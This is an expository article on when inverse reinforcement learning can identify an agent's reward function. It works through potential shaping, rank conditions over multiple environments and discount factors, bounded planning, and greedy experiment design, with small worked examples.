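# Identifying rewards by observing agents across environments with varied planning demands

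## Why does behaviour in a single environment leave rewards undetermined?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a field of machine learning, infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, according to how much the agent values it. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. In both fields, a record of choices usually has more than one explanation. Suppose a person can pick up a small prize nearby or go through a maze to a larger one, and she mostly takes the small prize. She may not want the larger prize, she may want it but dislike mazes, or she may want it but not think it worth the effort of planning a route.

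The observer can predict her next choice at the same crossing from the frequencies of her past choices, without knowing her rewards. The rewards matter once the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and hardly varied the tax, so past records are little help in predicting how buyers would respond to a lower one. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues got around this by estimating car owners' preferences and then computing what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. Such forecasts are reliable only if the inferred preferences are accurate.

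### Environments, policies and planners

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. The rewards r(s,a) are not part of the environment. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value function v(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s onward.

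Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function and an environment into a policy. A planner may be perfect, short-sighted, biased or perverse. Planning depth, h, is the number of future steps the agent considers before it acts. Planning cost is the reward the agent gives up to think ahead, at c units per step.

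Most of the theory assumes a planner with no such cost. The simplest candidate is a strictly optimal agent, which always takes the best action, but its behaviour shows only which action is best. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, a reward function that is constant everywhere makes all actions optimal and so fits anything such an agent does. They therefore study a soft-optimal agent, which plans fully but chooses with noise, taking better actions exponentially more often:

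π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

The first sum runs over the available actions a', and the second over the possible next states s'. Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent's choices approach uniform randomness as the noise level λ grows, and approach always taking the best action as λ shrinks towards zero. In this model, v(s) also includes a small bonus for randomness, so v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

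Economists derive the same rule from different assumptions. Their agent always takes the best action, but shocks that the observer cannot see slightly change each action's value. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts yield identical policies when the shocks follow a suitable distribution, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour which account is correct.

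Choice noise is different from limited thinking, though the two are easily confused. A soft-optimal agent computes its action values correctly but chooses among them noisily. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this choice rule does not respect the bounded rationality of humans, because following it requires perfectly estimated action values. A large λ therefore does not represent a large c. For example, someone who has not thought past the entrance of the maze has not worked out one of the values that the rule requires.

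### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose now that the observer knows everything except the rewards: T, γ, λ and the exact policy. For T and π this is a fair idealisation, since a long enough record that keeps returning to every state and action yields both by counting. With the expression for v above, the choice rule shortens to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and moving r to one side gives

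r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

The true reward and the true value function satisfy the equation, but Cao and colleagues prove that any function v also satisfies it with some reward r. Whatever number v assigns to each state, a soft-optimal agent with the r computed from the formula will have v as its value function and follow exactly the observed policy, and this is the only such r for that v.

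The proof is short. Let g(s) be the gap between the value that the new reward really yields in state s and the number picked for that state, divided by λ. Substituting the formula into the expression for v gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s')).

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, and each exponent is γ times an average of gaps. In the state with the smallest gap, this means the gap is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative when γ is below 1. Similarly, the largest gap is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Every gap is therefore zero, and the picked numbers are the values.

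Counting unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent observations. This leaves |S| numbers, one for each state, that the observer can choose freely. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 unknowns and 400 observations, which leaves 100 free numbers. Watching the agent for longer does not help, because this count already assumes that the observer knows the exact policy.

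The crossing example shows what the free numbers represent. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the person takes the small prize 73 per cent of the time, which means that taking it is worth 1 more to her than entering the maze. Taking the small prize ends the game. Entering the maze leads one step later to the large prize, which also ends the game. Suppose the small prize is worth 1 to her. If entering the maze has a reward of 0, the large prize must be worth 0. But if entering is unpleasant, with a reward of −9, a large prize worth 10 fits her behaviour equally well, because 10 discounted by one step is 9, which cancels the −9. Any other pair of rewards that cancels in this way also fits.

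A soft-optimal agent's choices depend only on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads. According to Kang, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of their appeal is immediate. One can set v to zero everywhere, which reduces the formula to r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). An action's reward is then higher the more often the agent takes it, and the future plays no part. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume such a myopic agent.

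Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for the one for the starting state, which no action can change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that potential shaping is the only ambiguity a soft-optimal policy leaves when rewards take the form r(s,a). If the reward may also depend on the next state, more rewards fit the same policy, because one can move reward among the possible next states as long as the average stays the same.

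The result appeared earlier in economics, and Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite to much more general sets of states and actions.

### Differences that no experiment can reveal

Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding the same number to every reward raises the value of every state by an equal amount, so no comparison between actions changes, in this environment or any other. In the formula, raising v by a constant b raises r by (1 − γ)b everywhere. This accounts for one of the |S| free numbers. The reward is identified up to a constant when every reward function that fits the behaviour equals the true one plus a constant.

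Doubling all rewards and the noise level λ together leaves the ratio Q/λ, and therefore the policy, unchanged. Knowing λ lets an observer determine the scale of the rewards, which she otherwise cannot do, however many environments she tries.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability covers differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour, which they regard as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two meaningfully different reward functions both fit the behaviour observed so far. They assume strictly optimal agents and rewards attached to states, so the scale of the reward never affects behaviour. They also have to treat the constant reward function as a representational case, because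 it fits every possible experiment. With a soft-optimal agent, a constant reward can be ruled out. If all states offer the same number of actions, the agent would choose evenly among them under a constant reward, so any uneven choice shows that the reward isn't constant.

Their example is a grid of squares with walls, where an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. With the walls in their original positions, this behaviour could mean that only x is rewarding, or that a second square y carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The experimenter then moves the walls. The agent's behaviour in one new layout shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which relates the sizes of the two rewards.

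The experimenter can similarly rebuild the crossing so that the room with the small prize leads to the large one and the maze entrance leads straight out. The person who doesn't care about the large prize still takes the small one 73 per cent of the time. The person who values the large prize at 10 and entering the maze at −9 now faces a difference of 19 instead of 1, and almost always takes the small prize. Cao and colleagues prove that for soft-optimal agents, two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

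Whether the ambiguity is harmful thus depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues consider it harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. This holds for computing a good policy in the original environment, but may not hold in a changed one. They prove that when rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, the inferred reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old.

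An analyst can fix the free numbers by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same family of compatible rewards and then selects one member by a least-squares criterion. Economists usually pick one action in each state, the anchor action, and take its reward as known, often as zero. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, which is right for the observed environment because some reward with the required zeros always fits there. In other environments, the convention can give wrong forecasts. If the person at the crossing has rewards of −9 and 10, an analyst who sets both to zero will forecast 73 per cent for the rebuilt crossing, where the true figure is close to 100. The convention is safe in a new environment if the anchored rewards are actually known, as the price of a new engine may be in a model of when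 to replace bus engines.

### Reward or planner

All of this assumed that the person plans fully. If she doesn't, there is a further ambiguity, unrelated to immediate and future reward. She might look only one step ahead (h = 1) because the cost c of thinking about a second step exceeds what she expects to gain from it. She then compares the small prize, worth 1, with entering the maze, worth 0, and takes the small prize 73 per cent of the time. She would do this even if the large prize were worth 100 to her, because her comparison doesn't include it.

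| The person | Entering the maze | Large prize | Takes small prize, original crossing | Takes small prize, rebuilt crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plans fully, does not want the large prize | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| plans fully, wants it, dislikes the maze | −9 | 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| looks one step ahead, wants it very much | 0 | 100 | 73% | 73% |

Rebuilding the crossing identifies the person who dislikes mazes, but it does not distinguish the person who does not want the large prize from the one who has not thought about it, even though their rewards are very different. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this ambiguity as a third kind of unidentifiability, beyond the two that Amin and Singh describe. They consider it worse because observing the agent in many tasks does not necessarily resolve it. The observer has to infer both a planner and a reward function, and without any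 assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour.

People do seem to weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which people looking for shortcuts weighed the travel time they would save against the mental effort of planning away from a familiar route. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, observe that standard IRL nevertheless assumes soft-optimal planning over the full horizon, whereas human foresight is limited and varies from state to state within the same person. If we apply the standard assumption to the third person in the table and correctly value entering the maze at 0, we conclude that a prize worth 100 to her is worth nothing.

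## What does observing a second environment or discount factor add?

If an observer can assume that people plan fully, changing the discount factor distinguishes the first two people at the crossing just as well as rebuilding the crossing does. Suppose the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same. The person who does not want the large prize still takes the small one 73 per cent of the time. For the person who values the large prize at 10 and entering the maze at −9, the two rewards no longer cancel. Entering is now worth −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4, which is 5 less than the small prize, so she takes the small prize more than 99 per cent of the time.

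Each of the two records of behaviour is consistent with its own set of rewards. The true reward is in both sets, so how precisely the two records identify it depends on how much else the sets have in common.

### Two formulas for one reward

Let two environments have the same states and actions, but possibly different transition probabilities, T1 and T2, and different discount factors, γ1 and γ2. A soft-optimal agent acts in the first. The same agent, or another with the same rewards, acts in the second. The observer knows both policies, π1 and π2, and the noise level λ. The formula for a single environment holds in each:

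r(s,a) = λ log π1(a|s) + v1(s) − γ1 Σ T1(s'|s,a) v1(s')

r(s,a) = λ log π2(a|s) + v2(s) − γ2 Σ T2(s'|s,a) v2(s').

Since the left-hand sides are equal, subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

[v1(s) − γ1 Σ T1(s'|s,a) v1(s')] − [v2(s) − γ2 Σ T2(s'|s,a) v2(s')] = λ log(π2(a|s)/π1(a|s)).

The only unknowns are the two value functions on the left, which enter linearly and contain 2|S| unknown numbers. There is one equation for each action in each state, so |S||A| in all. With 100 states and five actions, that is 500 equations for 200 unknowns. An observer who can solve the equations for v1 can substitute it into the first formula to get the reward.

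Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, because some may follow from others. There is also always the harmless constant that no experiment can determine. Adding a number c to v1 in every state, and c(1 − γ1)/(1 − γ2) to v2 in every state, changes both brackets by the same amount, so the equations still hold.

Cao and colleagues give a condition under which nothing else remains. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, whenever two functions w1 and w2 satisfy

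w1(s) − γ1 Σ T1(s'|s,a) w1(s') = w2(s) − γ2 Σ T2(s'|s,a) w2(s') for every s and a,

at least one of them is constant. Each side of this equation is a potential-shaping term, the left for the first environment and the right for the second. The condition therefore requires that no change to the reward, apart from a constant, goes unseen in both. Cao and colleagues prove that in a value-distinguishing pair either the reward is identified up to a constant or no reward fits both policies. The second outcome is useful too, because it shows that one of the assumptions is wrong. Perhaps the two agents want different things, or one of them does not choose in the way the model supposes.

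### The rank condition

The definition is hard to apply directly, since it concerns all possible pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Write T1(a) for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is T1(s'|s,a), and I for the identity matrix. Each action then contributes a block of |S| rows to the system,

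[ I − γ1 T1(a)   −(I − γ2 T2(a)) ],

and stacking the blocks for all actions gives a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. Its rank is the number of equations that are independent of one another. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this rank is 2|S| − 1.

This follows from counting the independent ways v1 and v2 can change together without violating any equation. There are 2|S| minus the rank of them. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the only one is the constant shift already described, so the observer knows v1, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. If the rank is lower, there is at least one more independent way. It cannot shift both functions by constants, because constants satisfy the equations only in the fixed proportion given above. So at least one value function changes by different amounts in different states, which a constant change in the reward cannot produce.

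The two conditions are equivalent because I − γ2 T2(a) is invertible when γ2 is below 1, so if w1 is constant, w2 must be too. For three environments, the matrix in the rank condition gains |S| columns and |S||A| rows, and its rank must be 3|S| − 1.

The rank depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an experimenter can compute it before anyone has made a choice and without knowing the reward. The exact form of the choice noise affects only the right-hand side of the equations. Rolland and colleagues show that the same condition applies to a broad class of noisy agents, in which another strongly convex function of the policy replaces the entropy bonus. The observer still has to know which rule the agent follows, because assuming the wrong rule leads to the wrong reward. The class excludes strictly optimal agents and agents that take the best action except for random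 slips at a fixed rate, because their policies show only which action is best.

### When only the discount factor differs

Sometimes the environment stays the same and only the agent's discount factor changes. An experimenter cannot set a person's discount factor directly, but can get the same effect by ending the task at random. If the task continues after each step with probability 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as before.

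With a single set of transition probabilities T, the changes that go unseen at both discount factors satisfy

v1 − v2 = T(a)(γ1 v1 − γ2 v2) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the function in brackets, w, must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then w is a constant c, v1 − v2 is also c, and solving the two equations shows that v1 and v2 are both constant. The reward is then identified up to a constant.

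Conversely, suppose some non-constant w has the property, and write Tw for its expected next value. Then v1 = (w − γ2 Tw)/(γ1 − γ2) and v2 = (w − γ1 Tw)/(γ1 − γ2) satisfy the equation and cannot both be constant, so they give a false reward that fits the behaviour at both discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues state this as another rank condition. They fix one action a1 and stack the differences between its transition matrix and that of every other action, T(a1) − T(aj). The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1. The discount factors do not appear in this condition, so in principle any two different values will do.

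One of their examples has three states and two actions. Both actions lead to the third state with the same probability, which is 0.3 from the first state, 0.2 from the second and 0.5 from the third. The stacked differences have rank 1 where 2 is needed, so two discount factors do not identify the reward. The agent can influence whether it reaches the third state only indirectly, by first moving between the other two. A third discount factor is enough to capture this indirect influence, and the matrix for three discount factors has the required rank of 3|S| − 1 = 8.

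The same condition appears in a different problem. Cao and colleagues ask when a single environment identifies a reward that depends on the state alone. If r(s) is the same for all actions, then comparing the formula for two actions in one state leaves

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a1|s)) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a1)] v(s'),

which contains the same differences between transition matrices. An observer who can safely assume that actions have no rewards of their own therefore does not need a second discount factor. At the crossing this assumption would be wrong for the person who dislikes entering the maze.

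If transitions are deterministic, one can check the condition without matrices. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds exactly when every pair of states is linked.

### An example with two states

Suppose an agent faces two states, 1 and 2, and has two actions, stay and switch. With λ = 1 and a true reward of 0 everywhere, it chooses evenly between the actions at any discount factor. An observer sees this behaviour at γ = 0.5. If she adds u(s) − 0.5u(s') to the true reward, with potential u(1) = 1 and u(2) = 0, she gets a false reward that also fits the behaviour she has seen.

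| Action | False reward | Frequency under the false reward, γ = 0.5 | Frequency under the false reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| switch from 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| stay in 2 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| switch from 2 | −0.5 | 50% | 60% |

Under the false reward, state 1 is worth 1 more than state 2 at both discount factors. In either state, the action that leads to state 1 has an immediate reward 0.5 lower than the alternative. At γ = 0.5, the discounted advantage of arriving in state 1 is also 0.5, so the two cancel. At γ = 0.9, the advantage is 0.9, so going to state 1 is better by 0.4, and an agent with the false reward would choose it about 60 per cent of the time. The real agent still chooses evenly, which shows that the reward is false.

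No other potential w can hide the same false reward at γ = 0.9. For each of the four actions, w(s) − 0.9w(s') would have to equal the amount the false reward adds. Staying in 1 requires 0.1w(1) = 0.5, so w(1) = 5, and staying in 2 requires w(2) = 0. Switching from 1 would then add 5 to the reward, but the false reward adds only 1. Allowing an extra constant in the reward doesn't help, because a constant potential already produces one.

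For any u, the two stay actions require w = 5u. The equation for switching from 1 then becomes u(1) − 0.5u(2) = 5u(1) − 4.5u(2), which holds only if u(1) = u(2). So only constant adjustments are consistent with both discount factors. The rank condition gives the same result, because the difference between the two transition matrices has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and therefore has rank 1, as required for two states.

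The example also shows that a small change in patience reveals little. At γ = 0.55 instead of 0.9, an agent with the false reward would head for state 1 only 51.2 per cent of the time. The rank is the same in both cases, but for the gap to be twice the standard error, distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 takes roughly 100 observed choices, while distinguishing 51.2 per cent from 50 takes more than 6,000.

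### Numerical checks and estimated environments

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and five actions. They searched numerically for a reward that reproduced the agent's exact policy, starting from six random points. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, the search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about ten times smaller than before.

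They did not check whether their problem was value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues computed the rank for 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and it was 35 every time, the required 2 × 18 − 1. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because random transition probabilities have no special structure and a lower rank would have been a coincidence.

A more structured test used a grid of 100 squares on which the agent tried to move up, down, left or right. With some probability, it slipped and landed on a random neighbouring square instead. The reward depended on both the square and the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down and 10 for left. Observing the agent under two slip probabilities, 0.4 and 0.2, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant, with the discount factor fixed at 0.9. Observing it under two discount factors with a single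 slip probability was also enough.

The linking test explains the second result. A slip has the same consequences whichever way the agent was trying to go, so it shrinks the differences between actions without changing their pattern, and we can ignore slips when checking which squares are linked. Squares two steps apart are linked through the square between them. An agent that walks into the edge of the grid stays where it is, so a corner is linked to the square next to it because the agent can either stay in the corner or move to that square. Together these links connect the whole grid.

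In all these checks the researchers knew the transition probabilities and policies exactly. With real data the observer has to estimate them, which makes the rank unreliable, since a tiny error can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to have a high enough rank. The second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix is a better guide. The singular values measure how strongly changes in v1 and v2 in different directions affect the equations. The smallest is always zero because of the harmless constant, and the second-smallest corresponds to the least constrained of the other directions. Cao and colleagues note that if it is very small compared with the largest, errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

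Rolland and colleagues derive a test for whether the true environments satisfy the rank condition when the transition matrices are estimated. Their test assumes that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. The condition then holds if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. For the grid, with four actions and γ = 0.9, that threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples. Passing the test guarantees that an exact policy would identify the reward, but it doesn't limit the error from an estimated policy.

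### What the agent cannot influence

Some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer tries. For example, a farmer's choices on wet days show which jobs she prefers when it rains, but not whether she likes rain. She would behave the same way if every wet day were worth 5 more to her, whatever she did on it.

An exogenous variable, such as rain, is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains one, no number of environments or discount factors is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the variable affects the rest of the state, as rain affects crops, and behaves differently in each environment.

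A bonus that depends only on a variable no action affects is a form of potential shaping in every environment. Let b(e) be the bonus when the variable has value e, and let B(e) be the total discounted bonus the agent can expect from e onward. By definition, b(e) equals B(e) minus γ times the expected next value of B. This is a shaping term with B as its potential, and it is the same for every action. If the variable evolves differently, as in a wetter climate, B changes but b still has this form. Each value of the variable can have its own bonus, so a variable with 20 values leaves at least 20 free numbers, one of which is the harmless constant added to every reward.

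A variable can be exogenous, like the weather, even if it describes the agent's own position. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, if the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step and never slips, the colour under it alternates whatever it does. Its behaviour therefore cannot show whether it prefers black squares to white ones. This problem did not arise in the 100-square grid because the agent could bump into the edge and stay where it was, which gave it some control over the colour.

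Rolland and colleagues also added wind to the grid, with a new random direction at each step. Observing agents under more wind distributions narrowed the range of possible rewards until the fourth agent. Further agents did not narrow it, and the reward was still not identified. This is tolerable for many purposes, since a reward bonus for the wind cannot affect behaviour in a new environment either, as long as the agent still cannot control the wind.

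The second example is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and productivity, each with 20 possible levels, so there are 400 states. The firm chooses among 20 investment rates. Investment changes the capital, but productivity varies randomly, regardless of investment. The standard deviation of the random productivity shocks is 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in the other. The rank is 552, below the 799 needed for identification.

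The exogenous variable explains only part of this shortfall. A rank of 552 leaves 248 free numbers, and bonuses for productivity account for 20 of them. Some of the others remain because a second environment helps only with the parts of the problem that it changes, and capital follows the same rule in both environments. If the two firms also discount alike, shaping the reward with any function of capital alone changes it identically in both, so their behavior cannot reveal the change.

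### Known features and other restrictions

The observer can make up for missing variation by assuming more about the reward. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = w1 f1(s,a) + … + wd fd(s,a), with only the weights unknown. Rolland and colleagues add these weights to the unknowns, bringing the total to 2|S| + d, and add equations requiring the weighted sum to match the reward formula for the first environment. If the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| + d, the reward is identified exactly. If some combination of the features is constant, the reward can be identified at best up to an additive constant, and the maximum rank is one lower.

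In the investment model, the features are the firm's output, the capital left after depreciation and the amount invested. Their true weights are 1, 1 and −1, since output and remaining capital have value to the firm and investment costs money. The rank rises to 803 (2 × 400 + 3). The same two environments that left 248 free numbers now determine the reward exactly, with no free constant, because no combination of these three features is constant.

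This result depends largely on the assumption about the features, which behaviour can test only in part. If the analyst leaves out something that affects investment, such as a cost of changing plans quickly, the equations may have no solution, which would reveal the mistake. But if the firm's owners also enjoy running a productive firm, regardless of what they invest, that enjoyment would not change their behaviour. The analyst would recover the three weights correctly but wrongly conclude that the enjoyment does not exist.

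With known features, one environment may be enough. *Fast Rates* shows that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, a soft-optimal policy leaves undetermined only those combinations of weights that amount to potential shaping in the situations the agent reaches. These combinations don't depend on the true weights. If there are none, the agent's exact policy in a single environment determines all the weights.

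Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, replace the second environment with weaker assumptions. They study an agent in one environment, over a fixed number of steps, whose reward may change from step to step. Without further assumptions, the agent's behaviour leaves one number in the reward undetermined for every state at every step. They first assume that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

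Their other assumption is that the reward is built from a few features that the observer does not know in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the rewards for one step, having few features means the matrix has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute that a computer can minimise efficiently.

These methods select the simplest reward that fits, which is the true one only if the true reward is simple in the same sense. They also need a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues tested the first method on a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, with ten random rewards that each changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found every change at the right time. Given recorded runs of the task instead, it needed 8 million to do as well. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found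 only 1.1, because with less data a simpler reward fitted within the margin of error.

All the rank conditions assume finitely many states. If the state is continuous, such as a position or a sum of money, the potential can be any function of it, so the number of unknowns is no longer finite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the single-policy result to this setting, but not the two-environment condition.

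Cao and colleagues expect most of their results to carry over with some technical care, and they work out one case in full. In that case, the state is a single number that the agent's action shifts up or down, with random noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of state and action. The value function is then also quadratic, so it has only two unknown coefficients besides the constant. Observing the agent at any two different discount factors determines both.

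## Which environments should be observed, and what can then be predicted?

An experimenter can check the rank condition before she observes anyone, and she can often choose the environments. How many she needs depends on how freely she can design them and on what she wants to know. Predicting behaviour in one particular new environment can require fewer environments than identifying the reward.

### An experimenter who controls every transition

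Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities for every action. Because the agent is strictly optimal, she gets only yes-or-no answers from its choices, and must use them to infer the reward r(s) for arriving in each state s.

She first looks for the state with the highest reward by arranging the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state. If the agent stays in s, then r(s) is at least the partner's reward. The pairs do not interact, so one environment allows |S|/2 comparisons at once. The next environment pairs up the states that the agent preferred, and after about log2|S| rounds a single state is left. A similar series of comparisons finds the state with the lowest reward.

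The experimenter then sets the reward of the worst state to 0 and that of the best to 1, and makes both impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. On this scale the gamble is worth p, so the agent takes it if p is larger than the reward of its current state and stays if p is smaller. The experimenter can find that reward by binary search, halving the possible range each time. For a state with a true relative reward of 0.3, the search goes as follows.

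| Environment | Chance p of the best state | Agent's choice | Reward lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | gamble | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | stay | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.297, which is off by at most 0.016. Each state has its own p, so the searches for all states can run at the same time in the same environments. The total number of environments is of order log(|S|/ε), where ε is the error the experimenter will accept. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, she needs seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles, for a total of 20 environments. Doubling the number of states would add two environments, and halving the error would add one.

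The contests work for any discount factor, as Amin and Singh point out. They also work for an agent with a planning depth of h = 1, because the first step yields the deciding reward. One of the people at the crossing overlooked a prize worth 100 to her because it was two steps away. If that prize and the small one were each a single step away, she would take the large one. The experimenter avoids the problem of limited planning by requiring the agent to look only one step ahead, provided that the agent compares neighbouring states correctly.

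A single mistake by the agent makes the search converge on the wrong value. If the agent gambles by accident in the second environment, the range becomes 0 to 0.25, and all later environments narrow it towards 0.25. A careful experimenter would repeat each choice several times, especially near the end of the search, when the two options are almost equally good. With a soft-optimal agent she wouldn't need the search, because the frequencies of its choices measure how much better one action is than another.

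### Choosing from a limited set

Amin and Singh regard such complete control as unrealistic, and then consider an experimenter who must choose from a given set of environments. Each policy she observes imposes linear inequalities on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form a convex region. Further observations can shrink this region. Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume removed, or by the probability removed if the experimenter has a prior distribution over rewards.

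Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it picks the environment that looks best for the next step alone. How much an environment will reveal depends on the unknown reward, so the algorithm tests each environment against the rewards still in the region. For each reward, it works out what an agent with that reward would do and how much of the region that behaviour would remove. The environment's score is the smallest of these amounts. The experimenter observes the agent in the environment with the highest score and then repeats the calculation.

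Suppose the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with n environments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy algorithm comes within δ of that volume after n ln(V/δ) environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that an observation never removes more from a region than it would from a larger region containing it. So while the greedy algorithm is behind, some environment is certain to close at least 1/n of the gap. After B environments, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)^B of its original size, and this fraction is less than e^(−B/n). If n is 10 and δ is 1% of V, about 46 environments are enough.

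This guarantee covers only the region's volume. A region that is thin in most directions and long in one can have a tiny volume and still leave the reward of one state almost unknown. The algorithm also cannot be run exactly in most problems, because it would have to consider infinitely many rewards. In practice it has to use samples, so experiments are needed to measure how well it performs.

### The maze simulation

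Amin and Singh tested the greedy algorithm on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 maze. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The experimenter could add or remove walls between squares but could not otherwise change where a move led. She had to find the rewarding squares and discover that five of them were worth a tenth of the best one. Performance was measured by the largest error in any square's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

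After each round, a fixed rule picked one reward from the region. It favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. To see how low the error could get with a single environment, Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with ten penalty sizes. Even the best combination of maze and penalty had an error above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10.

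They then compared three ways of choosing a new maze in each round. The first placed each wall with probability 0.5. The second was also random but varied the density of walls across rows and columns, which gave more diverse mazes. The third, the greedy algorithm, drew ten candidate mazes from the second distribution and scored them with 1,000 sampled rewards.

After 25 rounds, the better of the two random methods had an error of 0.97, with a standard error of 0.24. The greedy algorithm had an error of 0.27, with a standard error of 0.03, and had already reached 0.97 by round 16. So most of the improvement over a single maze came from seeing many mazes, even random ones. But an error of about 1 is as large as the difference between a square worth 1 and a square worth nothing, so random mazes did not reliably determine the smaller rewards. The greedy algorithm was accurate enough to determine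 them. It was also still improving after the random methods had levelled off, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information.

The simulated agent found the best route through every maze. For a real animal or person, moving the walls would also change how hard it is to plan a route, so the behaviour would reflect both the rewards and the planning.

### Choosing with the answer in hand

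Choosing environments is easier for a teacher who already knows the reward and wants someone else to learn it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The teacher can demonstrate good behaviour, say which of two routes is better, correct a route, or stop the learner in the middle of one.

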